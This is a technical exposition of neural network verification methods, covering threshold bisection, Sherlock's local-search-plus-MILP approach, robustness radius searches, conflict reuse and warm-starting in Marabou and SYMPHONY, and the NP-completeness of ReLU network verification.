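The midpoint is the best choice if a yes and a no take equally long. In the running example, a no takes three times as many nodes, so it helps to choose lower thresholds, which are more likely to return yes. One option is to place the threshold a third of the way up the interval and, after each yes, raise the lower end to the witness's value. The first query, at about 1.17, returns yes and raises the lower end to 2. The next three, at 2.5, 2.17 and 2.06, return no, and the search ends with an interval of width 0.06. It takes 4 queries and 10 nodes, compared with 5 queries and 13 nodes for the midpoint.

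We can go further and set the threshold only τ above the best value found so far, so that a single "no" ends the search. No method based on threshold queries can avoid this last refutation, because the upper bound must come from a proof that no input reaches it, but all earlier refutations can be avoided. If the search evaluates f(3) = 2 before making any queries, the single query Q(2.1) settles the optimum to within 0.1 and takes three nodes, the same as direct optimization.

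Each yes answer may raise the lower end by little more than τ. On the running example, a search starting at 0.5 with τ = 0.0001 would need about 15,000 queries if it received the worst possible witnesses. The method therefore needs a way to find good values without querying the verifier.

### Sherlock: climb first, then ask

Dutta and colleagues combined these two parts in a program called Sherlock. It picks an input in X and improves it by local search. At each step, a linear program finds the best input among those that activate the same ReLUs as the current one, and the search continues from that input. The search stops when the gain is too small or after a set number of steps.

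Sherlock then checks whether any input reaches the value found plus δ by solving a MILP feasibility problem with Gurobi. If the solver finds such an input, the local ascent restarts from that input. Otherwise, Sherlock returns the value plus δ as its upper bound.

On the running example, let the first input be x = 0.5 and let δ = 0.1. The input lies on the piece from 0 to 1, where f(x) = x, and the linear program returns x = 1 with the value 1. The climb stops there because f decreases on the next piece. The answer to Q(1.1) is yes. The witness may be any input between 2.55 and 3.9, and from any of these a single linear program leads to x = 3, where f(x) = 2. The answer to Q(2.1) is no, so Sherlock returns 2.1 after two queries. With the branch and bound used above, the two queries would take four nodes in total, and the climbing would take a few small linear programs.

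Dutta and colleagues prove that the method terminates. Every yes raises the current value by at least δ, so there are at most ⌈(p* − v)/δ⌉ rounds, where v is the value at the first input. This limit is 15 in the running example. The linear programs give another limit, because once Sherlock has maximized over a piece, no later witness can come from it. The number of queries therefore can't exceed the number of linear pieces, which is four here. Neither limit guarantees a short run on a large network, which may have an enormous number of pieces.

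In tests of Sherlock, the average number of rounds ranged from 2, the minimum for finding both ends of an output range, to 24 across kinds of randomly generated network. One network with 10 inputs and five layers of 10 units took 407 rounds. With the same precision of 0.001 and a starting interval of width 10, bisection would need 14 queries for each end. Bisection's total is predictable, while Sherlock's depends on how many separate peaks the network has and how often a witness lands near the highest one.

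Sherlock's advantage is that it refutes only one threshold per end of the range, δ above the best value it has found. Bisection may refute several, the last of which is about as close to p* as Sherlock's. By the result from the previous section, this last refutation takes the most nodes, so refuting several thresholds multiplies the work by at most the number of refutations.

For comparison, Dutta and colleagues ran Reluplex repeatedly, using bisection to find the optimal value. They generated 100 random networks of each kind, with inputs between −1 and 1, and gave both programs 20 minutes per network. The table shows how many networks each program solved and its average time.

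| Random networks | Share of nonzero weights | Sherlock | Reluplex with bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 2 layers of 10 units | 50% | 100 (0.47 s) | 66 (2.5 s) |
| 10 inputs, 2 layers of 10 | 50% | 99 (1.65 s) | 86 (42.1 s) |
| 10 inputs, 5 layers of 10 | 50% | 91 (16.5 s) | 7 (433 s) |
| 5 inputs, 8 layers of 10 | 80% | 44 (167 s) | 0 |
| 10 inputs, 5 layers of 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Results were similar on networks trained to imitate known functions of two variables. On a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, Sherlock took 2.4 seconds and Reluplex about 14 minutes. With 500 units or more, Reluplex exceeded its one-hour limit, while Sherlock finished every network within ten minutes, including the largest, which had six layers of 250 units.

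These figures can't show which order of queries is better, because the two programs also used different solvers. Reluplex was a research prototype, and Dutta and colleagues report that many of its runs ended with an error before the time limit. But they ran it with a tolerance of 0.01, ten times looser than Sherlock's, so it needed several fewer queries.

They also write that a single MILP could compute the maximum directly but "can be quite expensive in practice", though their 2017 experiments do not compare this approach with their own. Their encoding uses one very large constant M for the ReLUs, and they suggest only quick ways to estimate it. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much a solver slows down when these constants are looser, so a single MILP with tight bounds on the hidden units could have done much better than one with Sherlock's encoding.

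Dutta and colleagues used output ranges to check whether varying a block of 5 by 10 pixels in one corner of an image of the digit 5 could change its label. Using Sherlock, they found that the score for 5 stays at or above 9.62 and that no other score exceeds 5.71, so the label can't change. This takes one minimum and nine maxima, but nine threshold queries on differences between scores would have been enough.

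### Several thresholds at once

With several processors, a program can query several thresholds at the same time. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) did this to study how small changes to camera images could push a simulated aircraft off a taxiway. The aircraft steers using images reduced to 128 pixels. At each time step, the method computed the image change, within a given limit per pixel, that moves the rudder command furthest, which a threshold answer would not have provided. It then passed the resulting command to the simulator.

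Julian and colleagues' algorithm searches an interval for the largest change in the rudder command. The lower end starts at 0, the value for the unchanged image. If no upper bound is known, the algorithm first raises the upper end until the verifier returns no. It then places N equally spaced thresholds inside the interval and runs N queries in parallel. The highest threshold with a yes becomes the new lower end, and the lowest with a no becomes the new upper end. Each round divides the width by N + 1, so the number of rounds needed to reduce an initial width W to a tolerance τ is the logarithm of W/τ to the base N + 1, rounded up. Julian and colleagues ran ten queries at a time with Marabou and stopped at a tolerance of 0.003.

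With five parallel queries per round, the search in the running example takes two rounds. The first round cuts [0, 3.5] into six parts and leaves [1.75, 2.33]. The second leaves [1.944, 2.042], which has a width below 0.1. The ten queries take 20 nodes, compared with 14 for plain bisection. If every node takes equally long, each round lasts as long as its slowest query, which takes three nodes. The elapsed time therefore falls from 14 nodes' worth to 6, so five processors make the search about 2.3 times as fast.

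Adding processors brings quickly diminishing returns, because the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the logarithm of N + 1. Ten processors reduce it by a factor of about 3.5. A program can save some work by cancelling redundant queries, since a yes at one threshold implies a yes at all lower ones and a no implies a no at all higher ones. The published pseudocode waits for the results of all N queries before it updates the interval. Processors can also divide up a single branch-and-bound search, as α,β-CROWN does on a graphics processor, which avoids examining the same parts again for different thresholds.

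Julian and colleagues found a sequence of images that steered the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre of the taxiway when each pixel could change by up to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found none when the limit was 0.027. Each step's disturbance was close to optimal for the rudder, but the search over sequences of steps was not exhaustive, so the failure to find one at 0.027 does not prove that the aircraft is safe.

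### Reaching the exact optimum

Bisection on an interval of real numbers does not terminate by itself. In the running example, plain bisection starting from [0, 3.5] only tries thresholds of the form 7k/2^m, where k and m are whole numbers. None of them equals 2, because 7 does not divide any power of two, so the interval keeps shrinking around p* without closing. Raising the lower end to the witness's value does not make the search terminate, because the upper end then approaches 2 without reaching it.

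On a computer the search does stop, as Strong and colleagues point out, because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. In double precision, the search in the running example would narrow to two neighbouring numbers after a little over fifty queries. The last digits would mean little, since by then the thresholds would differ from p* by far less than the errors a solver such as Gurobi tolerates.

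A finite search can identify the exact optimum if all weights, biases and limits of the region are rational numbers. On each linear piece, g reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corner is the solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Cramer's rule expresses the solution as a quotient of determinants. So p* is a fraction, and the size of the coefficients gives a limit D on its denominator. Two different fractions a/b and c/e with denominators of at most D satisfy

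|a/b − c/e| = |ae − bc| / (be) ≥ 1/D²

because ae − bc is a whole number other than zero. Once the interval is narrower than 1/D², it contains only one possible value of p*. This takes about log₂ W + 2·log₂ D queries.

In the running example, all weights are whole numbers and the corners lie at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so p* must be a whole number. After two queries, plain bisection has narrowed p* to the interval [1.75, 2.625], which contains only one whole number, so p* = 2 exactly. This takes 4 nodes, whereas reaching a tolerance of 0.1 took 14.

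When D is larger, the program still has to find the one fraction in the interval, which it can do without further verifier queries. Suppose D = 14 and bisection has left the interval from 0.640 to 0.645, which is slightly narrower than 1/196. The program starts with 0/1 and 1/1 and repeatedly forms the *mediant*, which adds the numerators and adds the denominators. The first mediant, 1/2, is too low and replaces 0/1. The next, 2/3, is too high and replaces 1/1. The mediants that follow are 3/5, 5/8, 7/11 and finally 9/14, which is about 0.643 and lies in the interval.

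These mediants form the *Stern–Brocot tree*, which contains every positive fraction in lowest terms exactly once. *Fast Rational Search via Stern-Brocot Tree* (Weyers and Vinodchandran, 2025) traces the search problem back to Papadimitriou and Reiss, who each published an algorithm for it in 1979. Kwek and Mehlhorn's 2003 algorithm finds a fraction between 0 and 1 with a denominator of at most n using at most 2·log₂ n queries plus a constant. This is essentially optimal, since there are on the order of n² such fractions and each answer at best halves the number that remain.

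These algorithms test whether a number β is at most the unknown fraction, which is the threshold query Q(β) when that fraction is p*. Weyers and Vinodchandran use queries to walk down the Stern–Brocot tree, so they don't need to know D in advance. One step per query would be too slow, since reaching 1/n takes n − 1 steps, so they double the number of steps in one direction until they have gone too far, then use binary search to find the turning point. They prove that about 2.585·log₂ n queries are enough, where n is the actual denominator, and construct cases that need about 2.419·log₂ n. Their algorithm also has to recognize when β equals the unknown fraction, which Q(β) alone cannot determine. A verifier can check this by adding a strict query, since p* = β if some input has g ≥ β and none has g > β.

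The exact method is only of theoretical interest for real networks. With a few hundred units, the determinants can contain products of hundreds of weights, and D can have thousands of binary digits. The search would then need thousands of queries, with thresholds that no floating-point verifier can represent.

It is more practical to use the structure of the network once a witness is available:

1. Record which ReLUs are active at the witness.
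2. Solve the linear program that maximizes g over the inputs with this pattern. Call the maximum v.
3. Ask whether any input in X has g > v.
4. If the answer is no, p* = v. If it is yes, repeat the procedure with the new witness.

In the running example, suppose Q(1.75) returns the witness x = 2.9, where f is 1.8. The linear program on the piece from 2 to 3 gives v = 2, and the verifier then confirms that no input has a higher value. Finding the exact optimum takes two queries and one linear program. If bisection has narrowed the interval first, the witness is more likely to be on the piece that contains the maximum. But another piece may have a slightly higher maximum, so the confirming query is still necessary.

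The confirming query's threshold is exactly p*, so rounding errors can make its answer wrong. A user of a floating-point verifier would use v + δ as the threshold instead, which gives Sherlock's guarantee. Proving that v is the exact maximum requires exact rational arithmetic.

### Optimization modulo theories

Solvers that work this way already exist for a more general problem called *optimization modulo theories*. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution, where the formula's conditions can be, for example, linear inequalities. Such a formula can encode the two states of a ReLU. Optimization modulo theories adds an objective, and the solver must find the best solution.

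*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* describes the four-step procedure above in general form, without reference to networks. When the solver finds a solution, it also has a set of inequalities that together imply the formula. These inequalities define a polyhedron, and linear programming finds the best point in it. The solver then requires the objective to exceed this value and continues. It can never return to the same polyhedron, so it must finish after finitely many steps. But it may go through exponentially many polyhedra that contribute nothing, so the survey recommends combining the method with binary search.

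Sebastiani and Tomasi (2014), in *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs*, describe two ways to build such an optimizer. Both minimize a cost, which is the same as maximizing its negative. The *offline* version repeatedly calls an unmodified SMT solver, as bisection does with a verifier. The *inline* version builds the optimization into the solver's search. Sebastiani and Tomasi call it more efficient but more complicated, and it requires access to the solver's source code, which is often not public. They added both versions to the solver MathSAT and found the resulting tool very competitive with existing tools for disjunctive programming, which is optimization with either-or constraints. They did not test it on neural networks.

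A follow-up, *Pushing the envelope of Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear-Arithmetic Cost Functions* (2014), explains how the inline search chooses between two kinds of step. Restated for a maximum, a *linear-search* step requires the objective to exceed the incumbent, the best value found so far. A *binary-search* step temporarily requires it to exceed a pivot, a chosen value between the incumbent and the upper end. In the terms of the previous section, the solver uses the incumbent as its threshold most of the time and occasionally tries a higher one, which lets it discard more parts. If the solver refutes the higher threshold, the upper end drops to the pivot, and the solver has to look again at the solutions between the incumbent and the pivot.

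Binary-search steps alone may never finish. In the running example, once the incumbent is 2 and the upper bound is 3.5, the solver refutes 2.75, then 2.375, then 2.1875, and so on forever. A single linear-search step shows that f cannot exceed 2 and ends the search with the exact optimum. The follow-up therefore requires the solver to return to linear-search steps infinitely often, although it may take any finite number of binary-search steps in between.

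These solvers can therefore find the exact optimum, which a floating-point verifier only approximates. Strong and colleagues mention them as an option for networks but note that exact arithmetic reportedly scales poorly compared with floating-point optimization.

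## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer

Bisection on the output value keeps the input region fixed and varies the threshold. An engineer may instead fix the output condition and vary the region. For an image classifier, this means finding the smallest change to a photograph that makes the network label it differently. The size of that change is the *robustness radius*.

### The radius as an optimization problem

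Let x₀ be a reference input, and call an input undesired if g(x) ≥ d. The robustness radius is the distance from x₀ to the nearest undesired input:

ε* = min { ‖x − x₀‖ : x in X, g(x) ≥ d }

The double bars stand for a distance. Unlike in the search for p*, the output condition is a constraint and the objective concerns the input.

In the running example, let x₀ = 1, where f is 1, and let the undesired outcome be f ≥ 1.5. Inputs from 2.75 to 3.5 produce this outcome. The nearest to x₀ is 2.75, so the radius is 1.75.

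*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the radius as an infimum, the largest number that is no greater than the distance to any undesired input. This definition also works when a strict inequality describes the undesired outcome. If that outcome were f > 1.5, the input 2.75 would be acceptable, and the distances to undesired inputs would approach 1.75 without reaching it. No minimum would exist, but the infimum would still be 1.75.

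A MILP solver can compute the radius with the same ReLU constraints as before. For the running example, we add a variable t and minimize it subject to x − 1 ≤ t, 1 − x ≤ t and f ≥ 1.5. With many inputs, each input gets two such inequalities, and the minimized t is the largest change to any single input. Other distances need different constraints, and *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives several. For the sum of all changes, each input gets its own variable that is at least as large as its change. Counting the changed inputs requires a binary variable for each input. Euclidean distance gives a quadratic constraint, which Gurobi accepts.

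In this minimization, relaxations give lower bounds on the radius, and every undesired input gives an upper bound. The first relaxation of the running example gives only the trivial lower bound of 0, because the relaxed value of f at the reference input x = 1 is 2.5, so that input itself appears undesired. Splitting the middle ReLU gives the exact radius after a search of three nodes in total. With the unit inactive, f cannot exceed 1, so that part contains no undesired input. With the unit active, the nearest input at which the relaxation reaches 1.5 is x = 2.75, and the real network also outputs 1.5 there.

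The two optimization problems are related through p*(r), the maximum of g over the inputs within distance r of x₀. This maximum never decreases as r grows, and the robustness radius is the smallest r at which it reaches d. In the running example, p*(r) is 1 up to r = 1.5, then rises as 2r − 2 until it reaches 2 at r = 2.

Because of the flat stretch, a tiny change to a threshold or a bias can change the radius a lot, which is not true of an optimal value. For d = 1 the radius is 0, because the network's output at the reference input x = 1 is already 1. For d = 1.01 the radius is 1.505. A large radius doesn't imply a large margin, since with d = 1.01 the output at x = 1 is only 0.01 below the threshold.

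### Bisecting on the radius

A verifier can find the radius ε* from yes-or-no queries of the form "is there an undesired input within distance r of x₀?" An undesired input within distance r is also within any larger distance, so the answer is no for every r below ε* and yes from ε* onwards. Bisection works as it does for p*, except that a yes lowers the upper end of the interval and a no raises the lower end.

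The argument only requires nested regions, which need not be boxes. It also applies to the blending range of Ghalan and colleagues. If the region contains every blend with at most a share t of fog, bisection on t finds the smallest share of fog that causes an undesired steering angle.

For the running example, the search can start from [0, 3] because f(3) = 2, so the region for r = 3 contains an undesired input. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives five queries. The node counts assume the triangle relaxation, rebuilt for each region.

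| Query | r | Region | Answer | New interval | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | [0, 2.5] | no | [1.5, 3] | 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | [0, 3.25] | yes | [1.5, 2.25] | 1 |
| 3 | 1.875 | [0, 2.875] | yes | [1.5, 1.875] | 3 |
| 4 | 1.6875 | [0, 2.6875] | no | [1.6875, 1.875] | 3 |
| 5 | 1.78125 | [0, 2.78125] | yes | [1.6875, 1.78125] | 3 |

The five queries take 13 nodes, compared with three for direct minimization.

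As in the search for p*, the witness can tighten the interval. The second query returns x = 3, at distance 2 from the reference, so the upper end can drop to 2 instead of 2.25. The procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues makes this adjustment. A linear program can lower the upper end further by finding the nearest undesired input with the same ReLU states as the witness. Starting from x = 3, with the last ReLU inactive, it returns 2.75, at distance 1.75. One more query, at r = 1.65, finds no undesired input within that distance on any linear piece, which leaves the interval [1.65, 1.75].

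Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill were early users of bisection for this purpose, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). At the time, researchers judged defences against manipulated images mostly by running attacks, programs that search for a misclassified image near a given one, and stronger attacks kept breaking defences that had looked sound. For each of ten images of handwritten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, Carlini and his co-authors used an attack to find a nearby image that received that label. They took the distance to this image as the upper end of the interval and bisected below it with Reluplex.

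Where the search finished, the attack's images were on average a little over 10% further from the originals than the nearest possible ones, so the attack was close to optimal on these small networks. Adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on attacked images, increased the smallest distortion that changes the label by a factor of 4.2. This figure is based on proven minima, so a better attack cannot overturn it for the images and networks tested.

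### Properties for which bisection fails

Bisection depends on checking whether *any* undesired input exists. Suppose we instead allow undesired inputs to make up at most 20% of the region. In the running example, with regions clipped to [0, 4], the share of undesired inputs is as follows.

| r | Region | Undesired part | Share | At most 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 3] | [2.75, 3] | 8.3% | yes |
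| 2.5 | [0, 3.5] | [2.75, 3.5] | 21.4% | no |
| 3 | [0, 4] | [2.75, 3.5] | 18.75% | yes |

Between r = 2.5 and r = 3, the region grows but takes in only acceptable inputs, so the share of unacceptable inputs falls. The property fails for r between 2.4375 and 2.75 and holds on both sides, so the result of bisection depends on the starting interval. From [0, 3], bisection tests 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, finds a failure at 2.625, and converges to 2.4375. From [0, 4], it tests 2 and 3, finds that the property holds at both, and continues above 3, so it misses the failing radii.

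In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) study regions in which a small fraction of inputs may be misclassified. They argue that regions without any misclassified inputs are too small to be informative about everyday disturbances such as a raindrop on a camera. On one network for small colour photographs, a conventional verifier could mostly certify only radii below 2, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. At a radius of 18.49, 70% of the regions still met a tolerance of 0.1% misclassified inputs. Their tool decides each radius by classifying random inputs from the region and applying a statistical test, so its answers are very likely to be right but are not proofs.

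They use bisection to find the largest acceptable radius. They assume that the number of misclassified inputs grows with the radius, which they say is unproven but usually true. The number can never fall, because the regions are nested, but the property depends on the share of inputs that are misclassified, which can fall, as the table shows.

Huang and colleagues recognize that the premise fails when the network misclassifies the reference input itself. The share is then typically near 100% for small radii and may drop as the radius grows. In the running example with x₀ = 3, it is 100% at r = 0.25 and 37.5% at r = 1. For such inputs they fix the radius in advance. They mention shrinking the radius step by step as an alternative, but consider it too slow.

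For DenseNet121, their average radius falls from 64.31 to 61.75 when the tolerance rises from 15% to 20%. A region that meets the stricter tolerance also meets the looser one, so exact values for the same images could not fall. The failure of monotonicity cannot explain the drop either if both searches start from the same interval, because they test the same radii until the looser tolerance accepts one that the stricter tolerance rejects, and the looser search stays above that radius from then on. The two averages may come from different images, or the random sampling may have affected them.

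### Verifiers that cannot always answer

With an incomplete verifier, bisection can continue if it treats "unknown" as "yes, a counterexample exists", but then only the lower end of the interval, the largest radius with a proof, is a valid bound on ε*.

Suppose the verifier for the running example computes only the root bound. For r between 1 and 2, that bound reaches 1 + 3(r − 1)/(r + 1) at x = 1, which is below 1.5 only while r is below 1.4. Bisection therefore converges to 1.4, although the true radius is 1.75. Evaluating the network at x = 3 shows that the radius is at most 2, which gives a valid upper end for bisection.

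With the triangle relaxation, a smaller input region never gives a worse bound, so the verifier succeeds at every radius up to its limit and fails beyond it. Verifiers that choose their relaxation by rules of thumb may fail at one radius and succeed at a slightly larger one. Bisection can then return a smaller radius than the largest one the verifier could certify. The verified property still holds at any radius the verifier certifies, and at every smaller radius.

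How close the certified radius comes to the true one therefore depends on the quality of the relaxation. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the relaxation for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They look for the largest radius within which changes to the numerical representation of chosen words cannot alter the network's classification of a sentence. Transformers multiply computed values with each other, and the verifier must replace each product by linear bounds. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q and k are both upper bounds on their product. An earlier method always used the same one of these bounds. Liu and colleagues take the smaller of the two, write it as q − ReLU(q − k), and then relax the ReLU with established techniques. At q = 1 and k = 0.2, the bound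 q allows a product of 1, while the smaller bound gives the true value of 0.2. Their method is still incomplete, so the radii it certifies are lower bounds on the true ones.

A complete verifier with a time limit has the same difficulty. When a query times out, Elsaleh and colleagues' procedure changes the direction and step size of the search and leaves both ends of the interval unchanged.

### Direct minimization and bisection on quantized networks

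QVIP verifies quantized networks, which store weights and intermediate results as low-bit integers so that they can run on small devices. A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized one, because rounding can create or remove robustness. Zhang and colleagues define the robustness radius as the largest r for which the network is robust. Inputs are also integers, so the radius is a whole number, one less than the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and bisection finds it exactly.

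The QVIP paper considers solving for the radius directly with an integer program and reports that this works only for small networks. It offers little evidence, since it refers to a website for the preliminary results and prints no running times for the direct approach. The difficulty plausibly comes from the size of the region that the program must cover. QVIP uses one binary variable for each value that a unit can output, up to 64 for a 6-bit unit, and interval arithmetic removes the values that cannot occur in the given region. In a toy example with radius 4, this leaves nine variables for one unit. When the radius is unknown, the bounds must hold over a region large enough to contain the nearest misclassified input, so fewer values may be removed. Relaxations of ReLU networks also lose precision over larger regions. In the running example, the relaxed value of f at x = 1 is 2.5 over all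 of X but only 1.6 over the region for r = 1.5.

QVIP's search first checks r = 1, then tries a first guess and increases it in fixed steps until it finds a radius at which the network fails, and bisects within the last step. If the first guess and the step are both 10 and the largest robust radius is 13, the search takes seven queries, at r = 1, 10, 20, 15, 12, 13 and 14.

Zhang and colleagues ran this search on 100 images of digits for each of two networks with 64 hidden units, allowing two hours per image. QVIP found the radius for 68 images on the 6-bit network, in 1,042 seconds on average, and for 59 images on the 4-bit network, in 1,007 seconds on average. The average radius was 9 for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit network. The comparison is rough because these averages leave out the images on which the search ran out of time, and those may differ between the two networks.

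The single-query results show why so many searches failed. The table gives the share of images that QVIP decided within two hours on a 6-bit network with 100 hidden units.

| Radius | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images decided | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28% | 69% | 92% |

Small regions are easy to prove safe, and misclassified inputs are easy to find in large ones. The hard radii lie in between, near the smallest radius at which the region contains a misclassified input. Bisection converges to that radius, so its later queries are hard.

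### Reusing refuted combinations of ReLU states

The queries in one bisection differ in a single number, so a verifier that starts each one from scratch repeats much of its work. Elsaleh and colleagues keep the conflicts from each query, which are the combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. A conflict remains valid when the threshold rises. They prove that it also remains valid for any new query on the same network whose input region and set of undesired outputs lie inside those of the old query. If an input satisfied the new query with those ReLU states, it would also satisfy the old query with them, which contradicts the earlier proof.

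The reverse is false. In the running example, the query at r = 1.5 proves that no undesired input makes the middle ReLU active. At r = 2.25, x = 3 is an undesired input that does exactly that. Which conflicts a search can keep therefore depends on the direction of its next step:

| Search | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| On the threshold d | d rises, so the new query can keep this query's conflicts | d falls, so it cannot |
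| On the radius r | r falls, so the new query can keep this query's conflicts | r rises, so it cannot |

This limits what bisection can gain from reusing conflicts. Every later query has a larger radius than all the queries that returned no, so it cannot reuse their conflicts. Those queries collect the most conflicts because they must refute every part of their regions. The reusable conflicts come from queries that returned yes, which stop at the first witness, and from queries that timed out at a larger radius.

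In the running example, the solver finds a witness at the first node of the second query, so it records no conflict. In the third query, it refutes the inactive state of the middle ReLU before it finds a witness in the active part. The last two queries concern smaller regions, so the solver can reuse this conflict and save one node in each, which reduces the total from 13 nodes to 11.

Elsaleh and colleagues built the method into Marabou and stored the conflicts in a SAT solver, a program for purely logical formulas. At each node, after computing bounds, Marabou passes the ReLU states fixed so far to the SAT solver. If a stored conflict rules out this combination, Marabou discards the node. The SAT solver may also deduce the states of other ReLUs. For example, if a conflict rules out unit A being active while unit B is inactive, and A is active at this node, then B must be active.

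The experiment used 1,000 images of digits, a network from the verification competition, and a tolerance of 0.001 on the radius. Marabou found the radius for only 160 of the 1,000 images without reusing conflicts and for 185 when it reused them. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but these led to only about eight discarded nodes or deduced states.

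The paper's headline speedup of 1.9 times comes from a different task, in which the verifier halves a region whenever a query times out. Each half lies inside the original region, so the verifier can reuse every conflict from that region. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. A third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the network's label for a traffic sign. Reuse reduced the average size of the set only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search often reached small sets sooner. When the answer to a query is no, the queries that follow concern different pixels, so they cannot reuse anything from it.

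A radius search could also reuse every conflict if, after each witness, the next query used a radius just below the witness's distance, so that each region lay inside the one before. This applies Sherlock's strategy to the radius. In the running example, starting from x = 3 and moving inward by 0.1 each time, the search takes at most three queries, at r = 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, and only the last returns no. On a large network it could take many small steps, as Sherlock sometimes did.

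Elsaleh and colleagues note that their conflicts can include ReLU states unnecessary for the refutation. If a path fixes the first ReLU as active and the middle one as inactive, the recorded conflict contains both, although the middle ReLU's inactive state alone rules out f ≥ 1.5. The shorter conflict would apply at more nodes, but finding it takes extra analysis.

### Warm-starting a MILP solver

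The inheritance rule looks only at whether one query contains another, not at how the verifier proved its answer. The proof itself sometimes covers larger regions as well. At r = 1.5, the refutation in the running example has two parts:

- Middle ReLU inactive: f = x − 2a₁ − 3a₃. Adding a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x − 1 and three times a₃ ≥ 0 gives f ≤ 1. The radius does not appear.
- Middle ReLU active: the same kind of sum gives f ≤ 2x − 4, and since x ≤ 1 + r, f ≤ 2r − 2.

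Both bounds stay below 1.5 for every r below 1.75, so one refutation at r = 1.5 settles every query below the true radius without further search.

A MILP solver can do something similar through *warm starting*, which means starting a new problem from the saved results of an earlier one. At each node, solving the linear program gives a bound that is a linear function of the constants on the right-hand sides of the constraints, like 2r − 2 above. When only these constants change, the solver can get new bounds by putting the new values into the old formulas. It can also keep the old search tree and its *cuts*, extra inequalities added to tighten the relaxation.

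Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tried reusing saved solver work when the perturbation radius changes, with SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver. If the radius shrinks, everything saved remains valid, though perhaps loose. If it grows, some cuts and bounds may be wrong, and the solver may have to reopen discarded nodes. The ReLU bounds l and u can also become invalid, because bounds computed for a small region may not hold in a larger one.

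Bosman and colleagues tested three networks that classify handwritten digits on ten images. For each image they first tried a coarse grid of radii, then moved in steps of 0.002 towards the radius where the answer switches, until a query exceeded the one-hour limit. Of 798 queries without warm starts, 474 timed out, and the timeouts clustered around the switch. Only 36 queries returned a counterexample. Bosman and colleagues believe that many of the queries that timed out also had counterexamples, which SYMPHONY missed because it has no attack to search for them.

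They then solved the same queries again, each time starting from a solved query with a different radius. The table shows average times in seconds; 256x2 and 256x4 are two of the networks.

| First query → second query | Network | Pairs | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no → no | mnist-net | 968 | 538 | 16 |
| no → no | 256x2 | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| no → no | 256x4 | 164 | 503 | 21 |
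| yes → yes | 256x2 | 120 | 142 | 731 |
| no → timeout | mnist-net | 30 | 3,600 | 877 |
| no → timeout | 256x4 | 140 | 3,600 | 341 |
| yes → timeout | 256x2 | 21 | 3,600 | 512 |

When neither of two radii had a counterexample, warm starting cut the solving time by 89% to 97%. These pairs seem to run from the smaller radius to the larger, which is the step bisection takes after finding no counterexample. The solver cannot reuse conflicts in that direction. When both radii had counterexamples, warm starting made the solver about five times slower, though these queries were quick without it.

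The results for timeouts are harder to interpret. All 191 of the listed pairs that changed the radius of a timed-out query ended with an answer, but 191 is well below 474, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest. It states that warm starts solved 300 of the timeouts, but the counts in its table add up to 255, including those where the solver started from a different image or network. The paper also reports no check of the new answers. Such a check matters most where the radius grew, because a cut that is no longer valid could remove a real counterexample and make the solver wrongly report that none exists.

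SYMPHONY is also not a leading verifier, as Bosman and colleagues acknowledge. Their encoding lacks the tight bounds on hidden units that modern tools compute. Those tools have less repeated work to avoid, so the gains could be much smaller for them.

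## Worst-case complexity of deciding, optimizing and approximating

The running times reported so far depend on particular networks and solvers. Worst-case complexity instead measures how fast the running time of even the best algorithm must grow on the hardest problems of each size. By this measure, deciding and optimizing are equally hard up to a polynomial factor, and approximating the optimum is no easier.

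### Threshold queries and 3-SAT

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP contains the problems in which every yes has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those in which every no has such a certificate. The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C". A choice that satisfies them all is a certificate for yes. There is no known type of short certificate that exists for every list that can't be satisfied.

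A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) claimed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired errors in both halves of the proof.

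The first half of the proof has to show that every yes-instance has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the witness itself as the certificate, but a witness consists of real numbers, and they did not show that one with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange use the states of the ReLUs instead. For Q(1.5) in the running example, the certificate is "first two active, last inactive". Given these states, a linear program can be solved in polynomial time to find an x between 2 and 3 with 2x − 4 ≥ 1.5. This also shows that a witness with reasonably few digits exists, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with polynomially many digits.

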